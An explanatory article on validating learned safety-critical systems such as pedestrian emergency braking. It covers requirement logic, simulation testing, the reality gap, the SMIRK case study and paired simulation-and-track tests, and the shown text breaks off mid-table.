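# Validating Learned Safety-Critical Systems in Simulation: From Requirements to Real Use

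## What has to be shown, and why simulators are used

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car, without any action by the driver, when a collision is about to happen. Many cars now have a version that brakes for pedestrians. In a simple design, a camera films the road, a neural network picks out the people in each image, and a controller applies the brakes when one of them is close and in the car's path. The controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. The network has a very large number of adjustable values, which were set by training it on labelled example images.

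Such a car has a learned safety-critical system, meaning that part of the system's behaviour comes from data and its mistakes can kill. Other learned systems dose insulin or control physical plants. Validating one means gathering evidence that it will do what people need once it is in use. Much of that evidence comes from simulators, which are programs that imitate the road, the sensors and the car. The example of the braking car is enough to introduce most of the ideas.

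### What the braking system has to guarantee

A requirement states what must hold in the world once the system operates, for example that the car does not hit pedestrians. This requirement is about cars and people, not cameras or networks. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set a stricter one for SMIRK, a research braking system that runs only in a simulator. It must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They include "only if" because a car that brakes hard for no reason can also cause a fatal crash. They call the two failures a missed pedestrian and ghost braking.

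The car's computer detects pedestrians only through pixel values and acts only by sending a brake signal, so engineers need a specification as well as a requirement. The specification states what the computer must do with the signals it can read and control. Meeting the requirement also depends on domain assumptions, which are statements about the environment that connect those signals to what happens on the street. For example, engineers might assume that pedestrians are visible at 50 metres and that the tyres grip well enough to stop the car in the remaining distance.

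The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out how the three fit together in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the relation to a learned braking system and write it as

D, S ⊨ R

where D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means that R holds in every situation in which D is true and the machine satisfies S. In this scheme, as *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) puts it, the work on requirements is complete once engineers have found a suitable D and S, and what remains is largely the technical matter of building S.

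Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates the relation with a car that should release its own handbrake when the driver wants to pull away. The software cannot sense what the driver wants, so the engineers instead require the handbrake to release when the motor speeds up. Under the specification, the software sets the brake control to "off" when the variable for motor speed reads "up". The requirement follows logically from this specification and two assumptions, that the variable reads "up" exactly when the motor speeds up and that "off" releases the brake. But on a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, and the brake releases when the driver does not want to move. The error is in an assumption behind the requirement itself, that the motor speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator.

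Van Lamsweerde repeats Jackson's example of an Airbus A320 that had a serious incident while landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The cause may have been an unstated assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. When a plane aquaplanes, it is moving but its wheels are not turning. Correct software does not help when D is false, which is why Zave calls the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

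### What changes when the system learns

Engineers can read S for ordinary software, but the most important part of the pedestrian detector has no S to read, because nobody knows how to write down which arrangements of pixels show a person. That is why engineers train a network instead. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) suggests treating the training data as the detailed requirements, since examples of inputs and outputs have replaced a written rule. But examples specify the output only for the images they include, and the training procedure determines the output for all other images in ways that no one specified. Engineers can still write a target for the network, such as the largest share of pedestrians it may miss at a given distance. However, that share is an average over a collection of images, while ⊨ requires something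 that holds every time. The guarantee therefore becomes a probability whose value depends on which images are in the collection.

Knauss (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, points out that developers also often leave their assumptions about the setting implicit, for instance in their choice of training data. If nearly everyone in the training images is an adult walking upright in daylight, then D includes the assumption that all pedestrians are like this, even though nobody decided to include it.

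Such assumptions can be very specific. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 production cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a track. IIHS, the US insurers' institute that ran the study, summarises the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothes, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow under any of the lighting conditions. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one. The CR-V had earlier earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The researchers do not know why two of the systems failed with the strips, so the failures should not be attributed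 to training data. Whatever the cause, any claim that those two systems protect pedestrians at night needs an assumption about clothing that excludes people wearing such strips to be seen.

### From a requirement to a test

The obvious remedy is to write down as much of D as possible. For a vehicle, the central part of that record is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and users for which its makers intend the system to work. A braking system might have an ODD of country roads, in clear daylight, below 70 km/h. If a car using the system then hits someone in dense fog, D, S ⊨ R still holds logically, because D was false. Someone therefore has to make sure that drivers do not rely on the system in fog. A narrow ODD makes the requirement easier to show, but it also makes the product less useful.

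Bennaceur and colleagues turn the domain into something testable by treating it as a space of parameters, such as the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, and the weather. A scenario describes a situation over time and leaves parameters like these open, so that each choice of values gives one test. Running the test produces a trace, a record of what the car and the pedestrian did, and a verdict rule decides whether the trace met the requirement. (Software testers call such a rule an oracle.)

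Both steps are harder than they look. The most obvious verdict rule, "fail if the car touches the pedestrian", would pass a car that brakes for every shadow, because it covers the "if" in SMIRK's requirement but not the "only if". The parameters also interact. With the dummy in white, the CR-V did not slow at all on an unlit track, but it slowed by an average of 95% under 10 lux and 62% under 20 lux. Someone who varied the clothing only in the dark, and the lighting only with a dummy in black, would have missed the 95% result and the fact that more light can make braking worse.

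Engineers could also test the detector on stored images, since they score most machine-learning models on stored data, but the next stored image is the same whatever the car does. In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what it observes next. If the car brakes early, the pedestrian appears to grow more slowly in the following frames, and the detector has more chances to find them. If the detector misses the pedestrian in three frames out of thirty, the car may stop with room to spare or collide, depending on which three. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, cites work in which the two kinds of test gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

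The loop can contain more or less of the real car. In the most abstract set-up, called model-in-the-loop, even the driving logic is only a model. The set-ups are shown here for the braking car, roughly in order of how much of the real car they include.

| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated or stands in |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software, including the trained network | Camera images, car, road, pedestrian |
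| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also some physical parts, such as the on-board computer | Camera images, most of the car, road, pedestrian |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, moving | The pedestrian, and some or all of the surroundings |
| Test track | Car, road surface, weather | A dummy in place of the pedestrian |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not specify which components are simulated, and prefer to ask about six separately: scenario, other road users, perception, localization (the car's estimate of its own position), actuation, and the computer with its driving software. A higher rung does not always provide better evidence. A track test with one dummy in one outfit has real brakes and real light, but it covers only a small part of the ODD, while a simulator could run thousands of variations overnight. Regulators ask for evidence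 from several rungs. UN News (2026) reported that a new UN regulation for automated driving requires manufacturers to demonstrate their systems through simulation, track testing and real-world trials.

### Why road driving is not enough

The same UN regulation requires an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human. The direct way to show that would be to drive the cars on real roads and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive.

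Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a clean run of n miles would be a surprise, and the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Turned round, after n miles with no events the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

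The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that automated cars have a lower rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

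A larger fleet would need fewer years to drive the same number of miles. But it would have to be on the road already to collect the evidence that is supposed to help decide whether to allow it there.

The bound applies only to the version of the system that drove the miles. If the developer retrains the pedestrian detector after 200 million miles, the new network may miss people whom the old one detected. Some of the old evidence surely still applies, but the mileage alone cannot establish how much. Lambertenghi and colleagues list the need for new evidence after software changes among the reasons why road testing is insufficient. Another reason they give is that road testing exposes people to the failures it is meant to find.

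A simulator avoids most of this. It can put a child between two parked cars at dusk ten thousand times, with small variations, on many computers at once, and repeat the whole set for the next version of the software. It does not produce a death rate by itself, because that also depends on how often children step out between parked cars at dusk. Its results also rest on assumptions that must be added to D, namely that the simulated camera, brakes and pedestrian behave enough like real ones.

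### When simulation and reality disagree

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. The two can differ in how images look, how people walk or how tyres grip, or by a delay of a few milliseconds. Many such differences are harmless. A simulated sky of the wrong blue matters only if it changes what the car does, and in a safety test only if it changes the verdict. Each test that could be run both in simulation and in reality therefore falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the car passes or fails in each.

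| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | Correct pass | False confidence |
| **Fails in simulation** | False alarm | Correct failure |

False confidence and false alarms are mistakes in assessing the car, not driving mistakes such as ghost braking or missing a pedestrian.

Filling in the table requires paired tests, in which the same system runs in the same scenario both in simulation and physically. The physical test usually takes place on a track with a dummy, so it also only approximates real use. A single pair is weak evidence, because some simulators give different outcomes when the same test runs twice. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat that as a separate problem from the gap between simulation and reality.

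How much simulator error is tolerable depends on the decision being made. Suppose a braking system would really fail in 20 of 1,000 scenarios, and the simulator reproduces 15 of those failures but also produces 49 false ones. About three in four of the 64 simulated failures are then false alarms. Of the 936 simulated passes, only 5 are wrong, about half a percent, but those 5 make up a quarter of the real failures.

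This simulator is useful to a team choosing which scenarios to take to the track. Sixty-four track tests will turn up 15 real faults, and the false alarms will waste some afternoons. It is less useful to an engineer who retrains the detector on all 64 failures, because most of the effort goes into defects of the simulator, and the changes might even make the real car worse. If the simulation is the last check before release, the 5 missed failures matter most, and reporting them as half a percent is misleading. The tester can tighten the verdict rule, for example by failing any simulated run in which the car stops less than two metres short of the pedestrian. That would probably catch some of the 5 but produce more false alarms.

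## Writing requirements for a pedestrian detector

A tester can write a rule that judges the whole car by whether it hits pedestrians or brakes needlessly. The detector needs its own requirements because it only receives an image and returns boxes, each with a score for how likely the box is to contain a person. Engineers therefore have to split "the car does not hit pedestrians" into one requirement per component, so that the car meets the overall requirement if the sensors, detector, controller and brakes each meet their own.

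People who build such systems find it especially hard to turn requirements for the car into requirements for the learned component. In seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, 19 practitioners from five companies described their work on automated driving and driver assistance. They could use the usual engineering methods to break a safety goal down into requirements for the car's functions, but those methods stopped working when they reached the network and its data. One practitioner could estimate how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators should draw the boxes in the training images, because that depends on how the software uses them. Another wondered whether finding 99% of the boxes was enough. Some clients had sent precise accuracy targets with data that made them impossible to reach. One engineer had given up on working from the top down and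 preferred to start with a few obvious requirements, test on the road and revise.

Researchers have not filled the gap either. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found little work that systematically derives requirements for learned components or links them to system requirements. Among the more complete attempts, one starts from what people can see and another from a list of hazards.

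### Human vision as the standard

Frost on a windscreen makes a car ahead harder to see, but up to a point people still recognise it. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turn this into a robustness requirement, meaning that performance must stay acceptable across a stated range of changed conditions, in this case a range based on what people can see. The experiments tested networks on pictures of cars, and the networks decided only whether a picture contained a car, not where it was. Applying the method to pedestrians would require repeating the experiments with pictures of pedestrians.

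The method needs a measure of how much an image has changed. The settings of an image editor will not do, because the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues instead define the visual change between an original image x and an altered image x′ as

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

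Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality that closely tracks human opinion. It equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the image gets worse. A Δv of 0.5 therefore represents roughly the same amount of damage whether frost or blur caused it.

Hu and colleagues used a published checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision to choose eight kinds of damage. These were frost, defocus blur, random noise, compression, changes to brightness and contrast, and two kinds of colour change.

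About 2,000 people then took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each kind of damage there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture, giving 80,000 answers in all.

The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find the tolerance threshold, the smallest change at which people became less accurate than they were on the originals. The threshold was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and only 0.48 for one of the colour changes. They also looked for the smallest change at which people's answers to the altered picture began to differ from their answers to the original. For changes in contrast, this happened at 0.28, but accuracy did not fall until 0.77. Such a gap can arise when some answers change from wrong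 to right and others from right to wrong, which leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Each threshold gives one class of requirement:

- **Correctness-preservation:** over all changes up to the accuracy threshold, the network must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** over all changes up to the consistency threshold, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is tiny.

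Prediction-preservation compares the network only with itself, so a team can check it on road footage that nobody has labelled.

To check a network, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 images, damage each image by a random amount within the allowed range, and calculate the average loss of accuracy, Δm, and its spread, σ. The network passes if they can be 95% confident that there is no loss, which means

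Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0.

ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of the noisy ones. Its accuracy loss was 0.0045 with a spread of 0.0061, so the left-hand side is about 0.0145 and the network fails the requirement. None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements at this level of confidence.

This failure is less serious than it sounds. Even a network that lost no accuracy would fail, because σ is always positive. To pass with the spread above, ResNet50 would have to score a full percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which is impossible because it already scores 99.53% on clean ones. Larger batches would reduce the spread, and an engineer could also allow a small, stated loss of accuracy.

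The size of the loss is more informative than whether a network passed or failed. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lost at most about half a percentage point under noise, frost, blur or changed brightness. One network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Another ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed pictures but last for consistency, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

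### Where the human standard falls short

Both requirements compare a network with its own performance on the original images, so a bad network can pass. In an example that Hu and colleagues use only to illustrate the arithmetic, ResNet50 is right on one of three original images and two of six altered ones. Its accuracy is one third on both sets, so it meets the correctness requirement. A pedestrian detector would also need a minimum accuracy on the original images, and human tolerance doesn't determine what that minimum should be.

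The experiment may also underestimate or overestimate how well drivers detect pedestrians. A driver usually watches a pedestrian for longer than a fifth of a second and can also see how the person moves, so a threshold based on single glimpses would be too lenient on the machine. On the other hand, the participants were waiting for a picture and had nothing else to do, whereas drivers get tired and look away.

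For a braking system, human tolerance makes more sense as a minimum than as a target, even if human eyesight could be measured perfectly. The requirement stops applying once a road is so dark or foggy that people can't recognise pedestrians. Automatic braking could save the most lives in these conditions, and radar or an infrared camera may still detect a person the driver cannot see.

It also covers only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include. In the US insurers' tests, reflective strips stopped two production cars from braking. The strips make a pedestrian easier for people to see, so by the principle in the paper's title, both cars should have braked. But none of the eight kinds of damage changes what a pedestrian is wearing, so these requirements would not have exposed the problem.

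Finally, each threshold applies only to one task and one kind of image. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on ImageNet images and 0.61 on the much coarser images in CIFAR-10. A manufacturer that changed to a very different camera would have to run the experiment again. This would not be especially burdensome, since collecting 5,000 answers, with each image shown for a fifth of a second, takes less than 17 minutes of viewing.

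### From a hazard to a number

The requirements for SMIRK, the simulated braking system from the previous section, start from what could go wrong on the road. Borg and colleagues wrote them using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover, in order, the scope of the safety argument, requirements, data, training, verification and the finished system. Together they produce 34 documents that support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The code, the images and the whole safety case are public.

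In SMIRK, a radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If the time is below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes with full force if both this check and a simple plausibility check succeed. The ODD is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

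The team began with a workshop, where they identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but ghost braking as much harder to control. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but can do nothing about a sudden stop. The table traces the missed-pedestrian hazard down to the data requirements.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
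| Hazard | The system misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement for the learned component | Identify the pedestrian in all valid scenarios once the radar gives less than four seconds to collision |
| Numerical requirement | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| Data requirement | Include images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD |
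| Data | Eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in everyday or office clothes, a child and a construction worker |

Other performance requirements lead to other data requirements. For example, the detector must locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm, so each labelled box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that does.

SMIRK's pedestrian detector must identify pedestrians in "all" valid scenarios, but the requirement one row further down allows it to miss 7% of them. Borg and colleagues modelled this limit on an earlier study of neural networks. They took another requirement, that the detector must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and then confirmed that it worked for SMIRK. Every step from the hazard to the requirements is documented, but nobody could calculate the 7% from the hazard, and neither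 number comes from a decision about how many collisions would be acceptable.

### What the tests found

The simulator produced images from 4,928 scripted scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders instead. The network trained on only three of the adults. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran the final check on 208,884 images, using a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training.

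| Requirement (within 80 m unless stated) | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least 93% of pedestrians | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The scores in the top row look low because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that had one. The position and speed requirements were easy to meet. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, when the requirement allows 100.

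False detections were the main difficulty. On its own, the detector produced twice as many as the limit allows, and about half of these were of pyramids. This is why SMIRK has the monitor. It contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder learned only from the training images, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the image is out of distribution, or unlike the training data. The monitor rejected all the simple shapes.

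The monitor also rejected people, which raised misses within 50 m from 165 images to 2,927 and the share of sequences with repeated misses to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count the sequence requirement as met because their results use a limit of 3%. But their written requirement is that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, which makes the limit 1%, so SMIRK with its monitor fails it.

Across all distances, the monitor added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. The construction worker's clothes were likely unfamiliar, since the three adults in the training data wore casual or office clothes. Each pedestrian appeared in the same scenarios, so about a third of the images within 50 m show him. This puts his miss rate at that distance slightly above 8%, which exceeds the 7% limit that SMIRK meets on average. It also conflicts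 with a separate robustness requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

The monitor worked as specified. SMIRK is required both to identify pedestrians and to reject input that does not resemble its training data, and these requirements conflict whenever a pedestrian looks unlike the ones in training. A design choice makes this worse because an object stays rejected once the monitor has rejected it, even if an image half a second later shows the pedestrian clearly.

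The detector also did worse than average when a pedestrian was at the edge of the image, missing 16% on its own and 22% with the monitor. There were only 1,031 such images, too few to affect the overall figure. But they show people entering or leaving the camera's view, and someone entering it may be about to step in front of the car.

### Good detection, and a collision anyway

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in closed loop. Combining all the values they chose for distance, speed, direction and clothing would have given 2,430 scenarios with pedestrians. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. In all 25, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first possible image and started to brake, but in two it still hit the pedestrian.

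In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. They met about a second later, with the car still going at 15.99 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the impact. No improvement to the detector would have prevented either collision. Both runs meet the system requirement as written, because it only requires SMIRK to start braking when a collision is imminent. The requirement implies that the car does not hit pedestrians only if we add the domain assumption that pedestrians come into view far enough away for the car to stop.

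Errors in single images can also make a system look worse than it is. SMIRK's testers count a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. A box around only a pedestrian's upper body may therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response. With the monitor on, all 23 remaining false detections within 80 m were poorly fitting boxes around real people.

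SMIRK never braked for a non-pedestrian in the system tests, but these tests are limited evidence about ghost braking on the road. The team ran 13 scenarios with simple shapes, then repeated each with small random changes. Even if these 26 runs were a random sample of everything on the road that is not a pedestrian, the 3/n rule from the previous section would only put the rate of ghost braking below about 12%. They are not a random sample, since they include no dogs, road signs or shadows. Borg and colleagues point out that a simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, and they regard the question of which non-pedestrians to include as open.

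### How long errors last

A braking system receives many images of each pedestrian, so what matters is how often it misses the pedestrian over the whole encounter. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives requirements this way for a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Current aviation guidance does not explain how to turn an acceptable failure rate into a requirement for the network. Pai starts with a limit of 2 failures in 10,000, which allows for an average of two signs per flight. The system has 12 images to find the sign and raises the alert once it has detected the sign in enough of them.

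Suppose that six detections in 12 images of a sign are enough. If the network's misses are independent, it can miss about 12% of images and still fail on fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. If instead it misses a sign in all 12 images whenever it misses it in one, it can miss only 0.02% of images. The safety target is the same, but the requirement for the network is 600 times stricter in the second case. Real networks are somewhere in between. As Pai notes, a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, and consecutive images of a sign look much alike.

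The York group that developed AMLAS had the same problem with a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start from the requirement that the car leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. They use the widths of the car and the lane, among other things, to work out that the system's estimate of the car's position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row. They then need to know how often the lane-detecting network may be wrong in a single image.

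Let p be that error rate, and let the chance of 143 errors in a row be at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the limit they use. If errors were independent, the condition would be p¹⁴³ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and p could be as high as 0.86. Nobody would want a lane detector that is wrong in 86% of images, and in practice its errors come in runs. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore assume that errors become more likely as a run goes on, by a factor of 1.05 per image, and arrive at p < 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 97.3%. One can reproduce their figure by multiplying the 143 growing probabilities together:

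p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

But with p = 0.027, the calculated probability of an error exceeds 1 from about halfway through the run. Capping it at 1 raises the limit on p to about 0.24. The same safety target requires an accuracy of 14%, 76% or 97%, depending on how one models runs of errors.

The final requirement is an accuracy of 88.9%. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the 97.3% against other safeguards in the system and the results of earlier tests, but they do not show a calculation. Their limits for recall (the network must find more than 91% of real lane markings) and precision (more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real) are still based on the stricter 2.7% error rate. Traceability does not make these numbers right, but it lets a reader find the step that relied on judgement instead of calculation.

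Some of the interviewed practitioners avoid extreme requirements for any one detector by using several, with different sensors and algorithms, so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss only one in 10,000. But the misses may not be independent, since fog or unusual clothing could make both detectors fail at once. Braking when either detector finds a pedestrian reduces misses but adds ghost braking. SMIRK brakes only when the radar, the network and the monitor all agree, which reduces ghost braking but adds misses.

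### One number for many situations

A limit on the average miss rate lets good results in common situations make up for bad ones in rare situations. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain, and 5% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, its overall miss rate is just under 2%.

Shahbeigi and colleagues deal with this by dividing the ODD into smaller domains, such as sun and rain, and stating in which domains each numerical requirement must hold. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do something similar with data from systems already on the road. Each situation gets its own failure rate, and the overall rate is the sum of these, each multiplied by how often the situation occurs. Each situation also gets an uncertainty, which for a record of successes and failures is usually 2/(n + 2) after n observations. With eight observations in heavy rain, the uncertainty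 is 0.2 however well the detector did, so a lack of evidence isn't mistaken for good performance.

Each added condition multiplies the number of situations. Three conditions with two values each give eight, and each of the eight needs its own data, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest keeping road surface quality and leaving out air temperature, which is sensible for detecting lanes. For pedestrians, dividing situations by weather and light alone would not have separated the construction worker SMIRK missed from the people it recognised.

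## A pedestrian crossing tested in simulation and on a track

Nobody knows whether SMIRK's two simulated collisions would also happen on a road. Finding out requires running the same tests in simulation and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) reported an early set of such paired tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a simulator to find situations in which a self-driving car came too close to a pedestrian, then repeated some of them with a real car and a dummy at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California.

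The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with three cameras, a laser scanner (lidar) and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm. Both this car and the simulated one ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that uses neural networks to find obstacles in the lidar data. Unlike SMIRK, which only brakes, Apollo does all the driving, so it also has to predict where a pedestrian will go and plan a path.

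### The crossing as a program

The team first built a digital copy of part of the site. They drove around the site collecting hundreds of gigabytes of lidar scans and photographs, turned the scans into a 3D surface that included the road's bumps and cracks, and covered it with textures from the photographs. They also marked the lanes, crosswalks and signs, and gave the real and simulated cars the same maps.

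In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. Three parameters vary between tests, while the starting positions and the walking speed of 1 m/s stay the same.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start delay | Time between the car moving off and the pedestrian moving off | 7 to 15 s |
| Distance walked | How far the pedestrian gets before hesitating | 4 to 7 m |
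| Hesitation time | How long the pedestrian stands still | 1 to 3 s |

Fremont and colleagues wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing the surroundings of a robot or vehicle. A parameter in Scenic can have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and in this scenario every value in a range was equally likely. A Scenic program can also state conditions, such as that one car must be visible from another. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) explains that the software draws scenes at random until one meets all the conditions.

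According to *VAST* (2026), which presents a newer set of testing tools that uses Scenic, the 1.x versions of OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard format, describe one fixed course of events. Version 2.0 added constraints, but Scenic still offers more ways to specify how likely each variation is.

### A requirement with a margin

The team's main requirement was that the car never come close to hitting the pedestrian. They wrote it in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time:

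G(dist > 2.5 m)

G stands for "globally" and means that the condition holds at every moment. The distance runs from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. Since the front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, a distance of 2.5 m leaves only 0.4 m between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

A formula like this shows by how much a run passes or fails. Suppose the distance must always be at least 2.5 m, and a run produces distances of 6.0, 3.1, 2.2 and 4.0 m. Subtracting 2.5 from each gives 3.5, 0.6, −0.3 and 1.5. The requirement must hold at every moment, so the run's satisfaction margin is the smallest of these numbers, −0.3, meaning that the run broke the requirement by 30 cm. If the third distance had been 2.9 m, the margin would have been 0.4.

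For a requirement that something happen eventually, such as reaching a destination within 100 seconds, the margin is the largest value over time instead of the smallest, because meeting the condition once is enough. When two conditions are joined by "and", the margin is the smaller of their two margins, and when they are joined by "or", it is the larger. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Enough separation in either direction satisfies this, so the margin at each moment is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet.

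This example also shows a weakness that the survey describes. Two aircraft at the same height and 3,000 feet apart have a margin of 2,500. If one climbs 50 feet, the margin does not change, because the horizontal distance is so much larger than the vertical one. Engineers can rescale the two distances, but only if they know the range of each.

The crossing has only one distance, so it avoids this problem. But a car that never started moving would satisfy the crossing's formula, as it would any rule that checks only for collisions.

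### Seven tests out of 1,294

The team ran 1,294 tests with VerifAI, a toolkit that draws values from a Scenic program, sends them to a simulator, calculates the margin of each run and stores the results. About 26 of the tests (2%) broke the requirement.

Plotting the margins against the parameters showed one main cluster of unsafe tests, in which the pedestrian set off without a long delay and hesitated after a short walk. Other unsafe tests had long start delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three were safe but close to unsafe tests in the plot (M1 to M3), and two were safe and surrounded only by safe tests (S1 and S2).

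On the track, a motor pulled the dummy on a low platform. The platform could not start by itself when the car came within a given distance, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and then released the dummy by hand. Setup and calibration took eight people half a day, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes.

### What happened on the track

| Test | Margin in simulation (m) | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Margins on the track (m) |
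|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | 4 | 2 | −0.44 to 3.69 |
| F2 | −0.59 | 4 | 3 | −0.92 to 0.74 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 2 | 0 | 4.70 to 5.39 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 to 11.88 |
| M3 | 3.35 | 3 | 1 | −0.56 to 3.86 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 3 | 0 | 0.29 to 6.00 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 2 | 0 | 3.86 to 6.50 |

In one run of F1, the car hit the dummy. Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% (5 of 8) of the track runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% (14 of 15) of the runs of tests that were safe in simulation were also safe.

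| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
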